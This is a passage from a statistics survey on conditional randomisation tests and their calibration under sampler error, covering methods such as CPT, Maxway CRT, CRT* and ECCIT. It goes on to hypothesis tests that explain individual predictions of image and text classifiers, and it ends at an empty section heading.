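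Reyero-Lobo and colleagues proved a related result for sequential bets on a model's loss. With an estimated conditional, the average payoff for a null feature can rise from 1 to 1 + λuv. Here λ is the bet size, u measures the sampler's error, and v measures how far the model's loss is from that of the best model, which ignores the null feature. In a linear Gaussian setting with squared error, the excess over 1 shrinks like 1/n², while the total variation bound shrinks like 1/√n.

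### Fitting the sampler on the test rows

Many analysts have no unlabelled data and fit the sampler on the same rows they test. The total variation bound does not cover this case, and the error can go in either direction.

Suppose the analyst in the one-feature example estimates the sampler's slope by least squares on the test rows, knows the variance and leaves Y unadjusted. Because the slope is fitted to the real column, it absorbs some of that column's chance association with Y. The real sum's standard deviation is then smaller than that of the resampled sums by a factor of √2, so a one-sided 5% test rejects only about 1% of the time. Berrett and colleagues saw this conservatism in their simulations and left its cause as an open question. Niu and colleagues link it to a known effect in causal inference, where estimated propensity scores can give more precise results than the true ones.

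Overfitting the sampler can make the test reject true null hypotheses too often. In *Multivariate conditional randomisation tests with unknown covariate parameters*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested groups of features with a sampler estimated from the test rows. In one setting, the test rejected true null hypotheses 17.8% of the time at the 5% level, even though the features were Gaussian, as the sampler assumed. Lin and colleagues explain that the real columns were used to compute the estimates and the resamples were not, so the real columns and the resamples are not exchangeable.

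This can happen when the variance is underestimated. One of their settings had 60 rows and 45 other features, which leaves 14 degrees of freedom after fitting an intercept. The maximum likelihood estimate of the unexplained variance then averages 14/60, or 23%, of the true value. In a distilled CRT of a single feature that uses least squares for both regressions, the resampled sums would have about half the correct standard deviation, and a two-sided 5% test would reject a true null about a third of the time. Adjusting Y accurately does not help here, because the sampler's variance is wrong.

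### Small errors across many features

A shifted statistic distorts small p-values the most, and BH compares p-values with thresholds far below 0.05. For a lone discovery among 500 features at q = 0.1, the threshold is 0.0002. In the worked example with 100 rows and no adjustment, the type I error is about 3.5 times too high at the 5% level and about 12 times too high, at 0.0023, at the 0.0002 level. If all 500 features were null and independent with this error, BH would select at least one of them in over two thirds of studies instead of 10%.

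When there are relevant features, the errors also feed on themselves, because each false selection loosens the BH cut-off for the others. Suppose 40 of 500 features are relevant and always selected, and every null feature has the same error as in the example. The expected results at q = 0.1 are roughly:

| Case | Type I error at the 5% level | Null features selected | Share of the list that is null |
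|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sampler | 5% | 4 | 9% |
| Both slopes 0.9, n = 100 | 6% | 5 | 12% |
| Both slopes 0.9, n = 1,000 | 9% | 10 | 20% |
| No adjustment of Y, n = 100 | 17% | 32 | 44% |
| No adjustment of Y, n = 1,000 | 72% | 368 | 90% |

Even an error rate of 9% at the 5% level doubles the FDR. A few badly modelled features can inflate it similarly. If only 20 of the 460 null features have the error in the last row and the sampler is correct for the rest, about 26% of the selected features are null.

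Errors in the conditional means of different features do not cancel out, because with a two-sided test a mean that is too high or too low makes the p-value too small on average. The guarantee of Barber and Samworth for p-values that are valid only on average therefore doesn't apply when most of the errors are in the means. Errors in the variance can cancel, since draws that are too wide make p-values larger. BH can also produce many false discoveries outside the CRT when analysts rely on a theoretical null distribution that does not fit their measurements, as *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (2019) notes.

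The total variation bound gives no useful protection at these thresholds because it adds the same distance to the error bound at every level. To guarantee that the error at 0.0002 rises by no more than a tenth, the distance would have to be at most 0.00002. With n = 500 and 500 parameters, that would take about 100 trillion unlabelled rows. Zhong and colleagues proved a bound that multiplies the level instead. For each resample, they take the log-likelihood of the real column under the true conditional minus its log-likelihood under the assumed one, then subtract the same difference for the resample. If the result never exceeds ε, the type I error at level a is at most a × e^ε, which is about 11% above a for ε = 0.1. If the result can exceed ε, the bound also includes the probability that it does so for some resample, and this probability has to be small compared with the BH threshold.

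With e-values, estimation error multiplies the bound on the FDR. If the error raises the average e-value of each null feature from 1 to 1.1, the e-BH bound rises only from 0.1 to 0.11, whatever the number of features. Keeping the average that low requires small errors at every step, because they compound. If the average payoff is 1.001 per sample, the average e-value reaches 1.1 after about 95 samples and about 2.7 after 1,000.

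## Checking and correcting for errors in the conditional distribution

Some remedies for an inaccurate sampler change how it draws the resamples, and others change how the test compares them with the real column. Another option is to keep the test unchanged, measure how often it fails on simulated responses, and lower the BH level accordingly.

### Reordering the observed values

The *conditional permutation test* (CPT) of Berrett and colleagues randomly reorders the observed values of X_j instead of generating new ones. The probability of an order is proportional to the product, over the rows, of the density that the sampler gives to the value placed in that row, so orders that put large values where the other features predict large values are more likely. If the feature is null and the sampler is correct, the observed order follows this same distribution, so the usual p-value formula applies.

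There are far too many orders to list, so the computer reaches a random one through swaps. In each round it pairs up the rows at random and decides for each pair whether to exchange their values. For a Gaussian conditional with variance v, the odds of exchanging x and x′, in rows with conditional means μ and μ′, are

exp(−(x − x′)(μ − μ′)/v).

With values of 1.5 and −0.5, means of 1 and 0, and v = 1, the odds of a swap are e^(−2), a probability of about 12%, compared with 50% under ordinary shuffling. Berrett and colleagues ran 50 rounds of swaps from the real order to reach an intermediate order, then ran 50 separate rounds from there to make each copy. This makes the real column and the copies exchangeable even if 50 rounds are too few to mix the values well. Using too few rounds only lowers power, because the copies then resemble the real column more closely.

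The odds depend only on differences, so a sampler whose means are all too high by the same amount gives exactly the right test. More generally, the density can be wrong by any factor that depends only on the feature's own value or only on the other features. Errors in the slope do not cancel completely, but they shrink. In the earlier example, X had slope 1 on Z, the sampler used 0.9, and the analyst did not adjust Y. The real values of X are more spread out than the sampler's, and the CPT keeps that spread. A large-sample calculation gives these type I errors for a one-sided test at the 5% level:

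| Rows n | CRT | CPT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 23% |

Berrett and colleagues simulated data with 50 rows and 20 other features, using a sampler that wrongly assumed a linear mean. In many of their settings, the CPT had far lower excess type I error than the CRT and only slightly lower power. With a good sampler, the choice of test hardly matters. On 7,346 bicycle rides, with a sampler fitted to 149,912 other rides, the two tests gave nearly identical p-values when testing whether a ride's duration depended on user type, date or day of the week, given the route and time of day.

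### Conditioning on a sufficient statistic

The CPT still needs estimates of the slopes and variances. Lin and colleagues avoid estimating them by holding fixed a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the column that contains all its information about these unknown parameters. Once the summary is fixed, the column's distribution no longer depends on them.

For one Gaussian feature, the procedure is:

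1. Regress X_j on the other features and an intercept, by least squares on the test rows. Keep the fitted values and the length of the residual vector.
2. Draw n standard normal numbers, regress them on the same other features, and keep the residuals.
3. Rescale the new residuals to the length of the real ones and add the fitted values from step 1.

The result is one resample, which has the same regression coefficients on the other features and the same residual variance as the real column, so the two are exchangeable whatever the true parameters are. A test that estimates the parameters and then draws from the fitted distribution lacks this property.

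Lin and colleagues applied the idea to groups of features tested together. They compared their test with a CRT that uses the true conditional distribution and with three CRTs that estimate it from the test rows. Each figure below is a type I error rate at the 5% level, from 5,000 simulated data sets with Gaussian features.

| Rows | Other features | Features tested | True distribution | Maximum likelihood | With degrees-of-freedom correction | With covariance shrinkage | Sufficient statistic |
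|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 10 | 4.7% | 52.5% | 13.4% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 80 | 50 | 10 | 5.1% | 11.8% | 6.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 80 | 60 | 40 | 4.5% | 100.0% | 97.7% | 17.8% | 4.5% |

The new test also lost almost no power. Its rejection rate was always within 2.3 percentage points of the rate for the CRT with the true distribution.

The method assumes that the features are Gaussian or belong to another family with a usable sufficient statistic. When Lin and colleagues gave the features heavier tails, the error rate at the 5% level stayed close to 5%, but at smaller levels it was appreciably inflated in some settings with the heaviest tails. BH uses those smaller levels, so a scientist who tests hundreds of features should check the error rate there separately.

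The three steps also need more rows than features, because the new residuals must be perpendicular to every other column. When there are more features than rows, Lin and colleagues assume that each tested feature depends directly on only a few *neighbours*, and use only those in the regression. The test remains exact if the list of neighbours is too long, but missing a neighbour can raise the type I error. If the list comes from independent data and is complete within the tested group, the increase is at most √(nf)/2, where f is the average squared error in the conditional mean caused by the missing neighbours, relative to the conditional variance. With n = 500, even f = 0.0001 allows an increase of up to 11 percentage points.

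### Adjusting the draws with a model of the response

A sampler's error in the mean matters only if the response depends on the same features as the error. *Maxway CRT* (Li and Liu, 2022) uses this fact to correct the sampler. Suppose X_4 depends on X_1 and X_2, while the response depends on X_2 and X_3, so X_4 is null. If the analyst redraws X_4 given only some of the other features, the test is valid when those include X_1 and X_2, because they determine the distribution of X_4. It is also valid when they include X_2 and X_3. The response is independent of X_4 given those two, so the test is a correct CRT on a smaller set of features.

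The Maxway CRT allows for both possibilities. The analyst reduces the other features to a short summary h that predicts X_j and a short summary g that predicts Y, then draws new copies of X_j from its estimated distribution given g and h. The test statistic may use the other features only through these summaries.

In the slope example, the sampler's mean is h = 0.9Z and the response depends on g = Z. The residual X − 0.9Z has a slope of 0.1 on g. The analyst can estimate this slope with one simple regression and add the fitted term to the sampler's mean. The same step works when Z is a combination of a thousand genes, because g is still a single number per row.

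Li and Liu prove that the excess type I error is at most the average of

Δ_x Δ_y + Δ_x|g,h,

where Δ_x and Δ_y are the total variation errors of the models for X_j and Y given all the other features, and Δ_x|g,h is the error of the small model given the summaries. The bound for an ordinary CRT is Δ_x alone. If Δ_x and Δ_y are both 0.3 and the small model has an error of 0.05, the bound falls from 0.30 to 0.14.

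The distilled CRT gets similar protection from its statistic. The Maxway CRT gets it from the sampler, so the analyst can use other statistics, such as random forest importance scores. However, it requires a second model, g. Li and Liu suggest learning g from records that contain a stand-in for the response, or from a different population where the response is available. In one application, they used data on the ethnic majority to help study a side effect of statins in a minority group.

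### Combining data from several populations

The rows used to train the sampler often come from a different population than the study data. Zhang and colleagues simulated this and tested two versions each of the CRT and the CPT. They measured the type I error at the 5% level, and the power before and after adding 200 labelled rows from another cohort.

| Test | Type I error | Power, study's own rows | Power, with 200 rows from another cohort |
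|---|---|---|---|
| CRT, version 1 | 12.4% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| CRT, version 2 | 6.7% | 24.0% | 12.4% |
| CPT, version 1 | 22.9% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| CPT, version 2 | 7.4% | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Maxway CRT | 16.3% | 26.6% | 14.6% |
| CRT* | 4.4% | 23.0% | 68.7% |

The CPT did worse than the CRT here, although Berrett and colleagues proved that its worst-case excess is no larger. Their result compares the tests only under the statistic that is worst for the CRT.

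Zhang and colleagues propose CRT*, which assumes that each feature is a linear function of a few others plus noise, with coefficients that can differ between populations. CRT* first estimates the coefficients from all sufficiently similar sources with a version of the lasso, then adjusts them to fit the study's own rows better. To draw a value, it starts with the predicted mean and adds a residual picked at random from the pooled data, plus a little Gaussian noise to smooth the distribution. Without the smoothing, the draws could take only finitely many values around each mean, and the type I error was too high in simulations.

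CRT* uses the other cohort's labelled rows by computing a separate sum of residual products in each cohort and taking a weighted average of the two sums. If the noise and the strength of the association are the same in both cohorts, the best weight for each is its share of the rows. The other tests in the table pooled the rows, which biased their statistics towards zero.

Adding a cohort requires assuming that the feature is nearly null there as well. Suppose a feature is null in the study but has a partial correlation of 0.014 with the response in the other cohort. With 340 test rows from that cohort, the bound that Zhang and colleagues prove allows the type I error to rise by as much as 13 percentage points. A rejection may therefore reflect an association that exists only in the other cohort.

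They applied CRT* to BRCA1, a gene that suppresses tumours, and its partial copy BRCA1P1, in 187 African American patients with breast cancer. Another 680 labelled rows came from white patients and 3,409 unlabelled rows from a public database. The p-value was 0.015 without the white patients, 0.010 with them and 0.055 with naive pooling. For 94 test rows, 199 other genes and five genes with nonzero coefficients, the condition in their theory requires many more than 230,000 unlabelled rows.

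### Weighting the resamples pessimistically

Tansey and colleagues keep an imperfect sampler for the HRT and change how much each resample counts. If the true conditional density P were known, the analyst could draw from the estimated density Q and correct the result by giving each resample the weight P/Q. Since P is unknown, they replace it with a lower bound when the resample is evidence that the feature matters, and with an upper bound when it is evidence against. The p-value becomes

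p = (1 + total weight of resamples with a loss at or below t) / (1 + total weight of all resamples).

Suppose 4 of 99 resamples have a loss at or below the real one, so the ordinary p-value is 0.05. If those four get a weight of 1.3 and the other 95 a weight of 0.8, the p-value rises to 6.2/82.2, or about 0.075.

Their Theorem 1 shows that, if the bounds hold on average within each group of resamples, the weighted p-value converges to a value no smaller than the true p-value as B grows. A sentence just before the theorem in the preprint reverses this inequality, but the theorem states the direction that a conservative test needs.

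Tansey and colleagues fit each of the 100 networks per feature to a bootstrap sample (n rows drawn with replacement) and use a low and a high percentile of the 100 densities as the bounds. A column's true weight is a product of n ratios, which would vary greatly, so they use its nth root. This keeps the weights near 1, but they may no longer satisfy the theorem's conditions.

On the benchmark with 500 features, using only the median of the 100 densities still left too many small p-values among null features. Bounds covering the middle 20–30% of the densities brought the FDR close to its 10% target. Bounds covering the middle 90% reduced the FDR to about 5%, with a power of 28%. Tansey and colleagues choose the width of the bounds from the data for continuous features and recommend the 5th and 95th percentiles for other types.

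The spread among bootstrap networks measures random error but not error that all the networks share. If a penalty shrinks every fitted slope from 1 to about 0.9, the 100 densities will be similar and the weights will barely change.

### Training a second model on redrawn data

A bad sampler, like shuffling, creates combinations of features that the training data did not contain. The HRT's model then predicts poorly on every resample, so a null feature's real column looks informative by comparison.

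Sudarshan, Puli and colleagues (2021), in *CONTRA*, add a second model to counter this. They fit one model to the real data and another to the same data with the tested feature replaced by draws from the sampler. The statistic uses an equal mixture of the two. Because the second model is trained on redrawn data, it predicts well on the resamples, which lowers their loss and raises the p-value of a null feature. For a relevant feature, the first model still gains from the real values, and they show that the power can approach 100% with enough data. Testing m features takes m + 1 fits, compared with one for the HRT.

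CONTRA reduces the error but does not guarantee any particular level. It did badly in the comparisons below, probably because the sampler was poor and neither model was refitted for each resample.

### Calibrating against an adversary

Pan and colleagues treat the test as a black box that may be wrong for any reason. Their method, *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (ECCIT), searches for the responses on which the test performs worst:

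1. An *adversary*, which is an optimization program, chooses a subset of the real features and a function of them. It generates responses as that function plus noise, so every feature outside the subset is null by construction.
2. The program adjusts the subset and the function to make the false discovery proportion after BH as large as possible, averaged over bootstrap samples of the feature rows.
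3. With the worst response function fixed, the computer generates many more data sets, runs the whole test on each, and records the average false discovery proportion φ(t) when BH runs at level t.
4. The analyst runs BH on the real p-values at the largest level t for which φ(t) is at most q.

Suppose q = 0.2 and the adversary raises the average proportion to 0.40 at t = 0.2, 0.28 at t = 0.1 and 0.20 at t = 0.05. The analyst then runs BH at 0.05 instead of 0.2, so a lone discovery needs a p-value four times smaller and about four times as many resamples.

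The theorem is that the FDR stays at or below q if the real response follows one of the functions and noise distributions available to the adversary. The reason is simple, since the real response can then be no worse for the test than the worst one. The proof, in the supplement, uses a more cautious version of φ. Let L(t) be the average amount by which the false discovery proportion exceeds t, counting zero when it does not. The proof shows that

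FDR ≤ t + L(t) + ε,

where L(t) comes from the adversary that the program found and ε is how far it falls short of the true worst case. Nobody knows ε, because the program searches over subsets of features and the weights of a neural network and may stop at a mediocre solution. The adversary must also be nearly the worst at the lowered level, not only at q.

The cautious version lowers the BH level even for a perfect test. If all features are null and BH at t = 0.1 makes a false discovery in exactly 10% of studies, then L(t) is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the bound is 0.19. The level would have to be about 0.05 for the bound to be 0.1.

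For their main benchmark, Pan and colleagues used gene expression in cancer cell lines, the same kind of data as in the drug study. They log-transformed the data, standardized each gene, and drew a table of 200 cell lines by 25 genes for each of 100 runs. They generated nonlinear responses from some of the genes and applied BH at target FDRs from 0 to 0.30. The calibrated versions of the HRT and the generalized covariance measure (GCM) kept the FDR close to its target. CONTRA selected many relevant genes, but a high proportion of its selections were null.

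They repeated the experiment with two smaller public data sets, one with 300 samples and 30 measurements of breast tumours and the other with 100 wines and 13 chemical measurements. The results at a target of 0.15 were:

| Method | FDR, breast data | Valid power, breast data | FDR, wine data | Valid power, wine data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCM | 0.181 | 0.125 | 0.244 | 0.255 |
| GCM, calibrated | 0.075 | 0.177 | 0.158 | 0.333 |
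| HRT | 0.388 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.370 |
| HRT, calibrated | 0.159 | 0.137 | 0.076 | 0.370 |
| CONTRA with the HRT | 0.502 | 0.010 | 0.375 | 0.092 |
| CONTRA with a faster CRT | 0.562 | 0.008 | 0.405 | 0.068 |

*Valid power* is set to zero when the FDR is clearly above the target, so calibration can raise valid power while selecting fewer features. By the printed definition, the uncalibrated HRT should have a valid power of exactly zero on the breast data. The reported value is not zero, so the team may have applied the rule to each run separately. Their HRT also used a normal approximation to the resampled losses, which may explain some of its excess FDR. The printed p-value formula has the comparison in the wrong direction for a loss, so anyone reimplementing the HRT should reverse it.

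These benchmarks favour the method. The responses were sums of linear terms and S-shaped curves with Gaussian noise, which a small neural network can imitate, and the calibration used a small neural network as its adversary. The data sets also had at least seven rows per feature, whereas calibration is needed most when there are more features than rows.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of adversary. If the class of functions is too simple, the correction is too small, and if it is too flexible, BH selects almost nothing. Their adversary adds noise that does not depend on the features, so it can't generate a response whose spread grows with Z. In an earlier example, the spread of both X and Y grew with Z, and a test using a sampler with constant variance rejected a true null 26% of the time. This adversary would not detect that sampler's error.

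### Simulating responses on the real features

An analyst can run a simpler version of this check, without an adversary, by keeping the real feature table and replacing only the response. The correlations among the features and the sampler's errors are then the real ones.

1. Pick a set of active features at random, for example 40 of 500. Fit a model of the real response that uses only those, on rows outside the final test.
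2. Generate a response from the fitted model for every row, with about as much noise as the real data seem to have. The other 460 features are null by construction.
3. Run the complete analysis on the simulated response, with the same sampler, data split, tuning and B.
4. Store the p-values of the null features and the false discovery proportion after BH.
5. Repeat about 100 times with new active sets.

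The sampler never uses the response, so the analyst can fit the sampler once and refit only the response model in each run.

The simulated response has to depend on the other features about as strongly as the real one does, so pure noise is a poor substitute. In the slope example with 100 rows, the type I error is 17% when Y depends on Z but only about 5.1% when Y is random noise, because the sampler's error of 0.1Z is then uncorrelated with Y. A noise response can still help locate a fault. If the null p-values are too small even with pure noise, the resampled statistics probably vary too little, as happens when the sampler underestimates the variance. If the problem appears only when the response depends on the other features, the conditional means are more likely at fault, and a better adjustment of the response should help.

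The N null p-values can be checked by plotting the kth smallest against k/(N + 1), with both axes on a logarithmic scale so that the small p-values BH uses are not squeezed into the bottom corner. Valid p-values lie on or above the diagonal. With 460 null features and 100 runs there are 46,000 null p-values, so about 368 should be at or below 0.008, the cut-off when BH selects 40 of 500 features at q = 0.1. Only about nine should be at or below 0.0002, the cut-off for a single discovery, so checking that region takes more runs. The p-values within a run depend on one another, so the standard error should be computed from the variation between runs.

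A single table can give misleading results even with a perfect sampler. If a null feature happens to correlate with an active one more than usual in these rows, it will get small p-values in every run that includes the active one. Pan and colleagues use bootstrap samples so that the adversary cannot exploit such chance correlations. But bootstrap samples repeat rows, so the sampler has fewer distinct rows to learn from. If there are unlabelled rows that the sampler was not trained on, the best solution is to take a new set of n rows for each run.

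### Negative controls

Simulated responses are only as realistic as the model used to generate them. A *negative control* avoids this limitation by using a real feature or response that cannot have the effect being tested. Single-cell CRISPR screens include such controls. In these screens, researchers introduce short guide RNAs into cells to direct a protein to chosen stretches of DNA. They then measure which guides each cell contains and how much RNA it has from each gene. The controls are guides that match nothing in the genome, so they should not affect any gene.

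Calibration is hard in these screens because cells with more sequenced RNA seem to have higher gene expression and their guides are easier to detect, which creates an association between guides and genes that is unrelated to gene regulation. SCEPTRE (Barry et al., 2021) is a CRT for this problem. It models the probability of detecting each guide in each cell from technical factors such as sequencing depth, redraws the guide's presence with that probability, and recomputes its association with the gene.

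The check is to test the non-targeting guides against the genes in the same way as the real guides and plot the p-values as above. With 50 such guides and 5,000 genes, about 25 of the 250,000 null p-values should be at or below 0.0001. These p-values all depend on the same 50 guides, so one badly modelled guide can produce thousands of small ones. A separate plot for each guide is therefore worthwhile.

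The controls need to resemble the features of interest. If the real guides appear in 1% of cells and the control guides in 10%, the check covers the easier case, because the distribution of a rare feature is harder to approximate. A shuffled column is also a poor control. It is unrelated to the other features, so even a sampler that ignores them will pass the check.

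## Testing whether a trained model uses a feature for a given prediction

The tests so far use a model to learn about the response, but sometimes the model itself needs checking. Suppose a model recommends a treatment for a cancer patient and lists the genes behind the recommendation. The oncologist may compare that list with the research literature before trusting the recommendation. If the list contains genes that the model ignores, the oncologist may wrongly conclude that the model misread the patient. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) use this example in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* to argue that explanations of single predictions need a controlled error rate. Their tests hold a trained model fixed, replace some features of one input, and compare the original output with the outputs after replacement.

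### Opposite answers for the same feature

The earlier model predicts 0.2X_1 + 0.8X_2. The response is X_2 plus noise and the two features have a correlation of 0.9, so X_1 is null. For an input with x_1 = 1.2 and x_2 = 0, the model predicts 0.24. Given x_2 = 0, X_1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.44, so redrawing it gives predictions with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.087. The real prediction is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.003. X_1 has raised this prediction even though it adds no information about the response beyond X_2.

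A feature can also affect the response without the model using it. Suppose the response is X_2 + X_3 plus noise, with X_3 independent of the other features, and the model is the same. Redrawing x_3 never changes the prediction, so the p-value is 1 for every input. With enough data, a CRT with a statistic that includes X_3 would detect that the response depends on X_3.

### A null hypothesis about one output

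An ordinary CRT with the model's output in place of the response does not solve the problem, because practically every feature of a typical neural network would count as relevant. The output is a fixed function of the features, so even a coefficient of one millionth makes the null hypothesis false.

Burns and colleagues instead define importance relative to a *replacement distribution*, Q(X_S | X_-S), where S is a group of features, such as the pixels in one box of an image, and X_-S is all the other features. Replacements drawn from Q should carry no special information. For example, Q might fill a box that contained an animal with plausible background. Let f be the model, x the input and T a statistic of the output, such as the score for one class. Under the null hypothesis, T(f(x)) comes from the same distribution as the statistic computed after replacing the features in S with a draw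 from Q, or from a distribution that tends to give smaller values.

A feature that the model uses can therefore count as null if its value is typical given the other features. In the two-feature example with x_1 = 1.8 and x_2 = 2, the redrawn values of X_1 average 1.8, so the p-value is 0.5 even though the model's weight on X_1 is the same as before.

### Two procedures

The *Interpretability Randomization Test* (IRT) applies the logic of the CRT to a single input. For each group of features S, it draws B replacements from Q, leaves the other features unchanged, and computes the statistic for each replacement. It then uses the usual CRT formula to compute a p-value from these statistics and the original T(f(x)), and applies BH to the p-values for all groups. The test does not require a recorded response. It has the same FDR guarantee as BH, and Burns and colleagues recommend the Benjamini-Yekutieli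 procedure when the guarantee must hold under any dependence among the p-values.

Drawing thousands of replacements per group takes too much computation when Q is a large generative model. The *One-Shot Feature Test* (OSFT) makes one replacement per group and computes z, the original statistic minus the replacement statistic. It then applies the knockoff selection rule, with z in place of the knockoff statistic W_j. If a null group's real and replaced outputs have the same distribution, z is equally likely to be positive or negative, as the rule requires. For a two-sided test, Burns and colleagues draw one extra replacement as a centre and let T be the squared distance from the output for that replacement.

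The proof that the OSFT controls the FDR requires independent values of z. All the groups in one input share the same original output, but the shared part cancels if the model is additive and the features are independent. Interactions and correlated features break the independence. For independent inputs with at most N groups each, Burns and colleagues prove only that the FDR is at most Nq. At q = 0.2, the rule also selects either no groups or at least five, so it works best on groups pooled from many inputs.

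### Simulations

In the simulations, each feature had a 30% chance of coming from an "interesting" normal distribution with mean 4. Otherwise it came from Q, a normal distribution centred on 0 or, in the correlated design, on a weighted sum of earlier features. One model had 100 features in 50 pairs and added a weight for each pair whose values both exceeded 3 in size. The other was a neural network trained to predict the sum of the absolute values of 25 features. The target FDR was 0.2, and these are the one-sided results:

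| Features | Model | IRT: FDR | IRT: power | OSFT: FDR | OSFT: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Threshold | 0.002 | 0.393 | 0.006 | 0.836 |
| Independent | Neural network | 0.139 | 0.979 | 0.212 | 0.962 |
| Correlated | Threshold | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Correlated | Neural network | 0.129 | 0.716 | 0.142 | 0.611 |

The IRT probably did so much worse than the OSFT on the first line because it used too few draws. With B = 100, the smallest p-value is 1/101, so BH at q = 0.2 selects nothing unless about 5% of the features reach that minimum. Only about 8% of the features in this design are non-null, and some of those get larger p-values. In the correlated threshold design, the replacement values are probably often also above the threshold, which leaves the output unchanged.

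Burns and colleagues also compared the tests with six existing explanation methods, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known. LIME fits a linear model to the black box's behaviour near the input. The two tests had more power at the FDR levels of interest, except for the neural network with independent features, where they roughly matched the best competitors. The comparison favoured the competitors by using the true answers to set each one's cut-off. But those answers came from the null hypothesis defined by Q, which LIME and SHAP were not designed to test.

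### Images and film reviews

The image experiment used Inception v3, a classifier trained on photographs, and an inpainting model that fills a missing box with plausible pixels. Burns and colleagues ran the OSFT on 50 images at q = 0.2. It selected 72 of 222 boxes drawn by hand and 50 of 169 boxes chosen automatically. The selected boxes often included those that contained the named object.

One photograph shows two impalas, and the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.904. LIME highlighted only the left impala, and the OSFT selected only the right one. Replacing the left impala changed the probability to 0.898, while replacing the right one reduced it to 0.307. For this image, the OSFT's selection matches the classifier's behavior much better than LIME's does. However, this is one example, and the replacements came from the same inpainting model that the test uses.

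The selections depended somewhat on the exact positions of the boxes. Burns and colleagues shifted the automatic boxes diagonally by one pixel, in four directions, and reran the test. On average, 75% of the boxes selected in either of two runs were selected in both. If each run selected 50 boxes, about seven from each would be missing from the other. Each run also used newly generated pixels, so part of the difference may come from relying on a single random replacement.

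Some odd selections came from bad inpainting. In a picture of an airship, replacing a patch of empty sky lowered the probability from 0.970 to 0.811 because the new patch looked unrealistic. The test therefore selected the sky. Replacing the airship lowered the probability to 0.052.

For text, Burns and colleagues trained the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it reached 93.1% accuracy. A second BERT model supplied replacement words. The OSFT tested 95,518 words and word pieces from 1,000 reviews at q = 0.15. It selected about 4% of them, and these tended to include strong words such as "terrible" and "wonderful". Testing words one at a time can miss phrases whose meaning depends on several words.

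The proven bound on the false discovery rate (FDR) is uninformative in both applications because Nq is at least 1. The 50 images contain 222 boxes, so at least one image has five or more, and the reviews averaged about 96 tested pieces each. The evidence for FDR control therefore comes from the simulations.

### Shapley values as collections of tests

The IRT replaces one group of features at a time, so it can miss redundant features. If both impalas had been equally clear, replacing either one might have left the probability high, and the test would have selected neither. Shapley values address this by averaging a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features.

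*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) defines a test for each of those subsets. For feature j and subset C, the test keeps the features in C at their real values and redraws the others from their conditional distribution. It does this once with x_j kept and B times with x_j redrawn, then compares the model's outputs. The IRT is the special case in which C contains every feature except j.

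Let γ be the average rise in the output, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, when x_j is kept. Teneggi and colleagues prove that the expected p-value is at most

1 − γB/(B + 1).

A rise of 0.97 therefore implies an expected p-value of about 0.03 or less when B is large. A rise of 0.3 gives a bound of 0.7, which is too weak to be useful. Averaging the p-values over all subsets with the Shapley weights, then doubling the result, gives a valid p-value for the hypothesis that feature j matters for no subset. Its expected value is at most about 2(1 − φ), where φ is the feature's Shapley value, so φ must be at least 0.975 to guarantee an expected p-value of 0.05 or less. In the paper's example, a patient's age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. Weight has the largest value, but its bound is 1.3, so none of these values establishes significance.

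Teneggi and colleagues illustrated the theory with a classifier that detects malaria parasites in blood smears. They divided each image into four quadrants, and each quadrant has one test for every subset of the other three, which gives eight p-values. When only one quadrant contained an infected cell, its Shapley value was close to 1 and all eight p-values were close to 0. When two quadrants contained infected cells, each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. For the one they examined, the test rejected only in the four cases where the other infected quadrant was hidden. The p-values near 1 in the other four cases carry half the weight, so the combined p-value is also near 1 and the combined test fails to detect a quadrant that clearly matters. They hid quadrants with the average of the training images instead of random draws, so the example is not a calibrated test.

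With smaller subsets, the test can find a feature important even if the model never uses it. Suppose a model outputs X_2 and ignores X_1, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. If C is empty and we keep x_1 = 1.2, the computer redraws X_2 around 1.08 instead of 0, so the output rises on average and the test can find X_1 important.

### Human-readable concepts

Single pixels mean little to a radiologist, who would rather know whether a model relied on the size or outline of a lung nodule. In *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) learn concepts from images with a deep network and use knockoffs to select the important ones at a target FDR.

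*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) lets the user name the concepts. It uses vision-language models such as CLIP, which turn images and words into vectors in the same space. The amount of "stripes" in an image is the inner product of the image's vector and the word's vector. An image's vector has several hundred entries, so about 20 concepts leave much of it undetermined. The model's output can therefore be independent of one concept given the others, so the CRT's null hypothesis makes sense again with the output as the response.

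Three tests check whether a concept is associated with the output over many images, whether it is still associated given the other concepts, and whether it affects the output for one image. Each test places bets sequentially, and a version of the e-BH rule limits the FDR. With 20 concepts and q = 0.05, if only one concept is selected, its bets must have multiplied the starting money by at least 400.

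They ran the tests on eight vision-language models. For ten animal classes, they treated each method's ten top-ranked concepts as its selections and compared them with human annotations. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.65 for the marginal test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for a linear model built on the concepts. These gaps are modest next to standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.14. The single-image test scored 0.93 on bird photographs, but there the concepts came from the human annotations instead of the models. On a set of everyday images without annotations, pairs of models agreed on whether a concept was important 71% of the time, compared with 96% for the birds.

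Like Shapley tests with small subsets, the single-image test can find a feature important even if the network does not use it. Teneggi and Sulam trained a network to count coloured digits in a grid, using data in which the number of green fives affects the number of red threes only in images that contain orange threes. The test found green fives important for the predicted number of red threes exactly in those images. A popular heat-map method highlighted only the red threes, which Teneggi and Sulam consider potentially misleading. But a network that counts red threes perfectly and ignores every other digit would give the same test result, because fixing the green fives changes how many red threes the redrawn images contain. The heat map may have shown more accurately which digits the network uses.

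### Language models that answer at random

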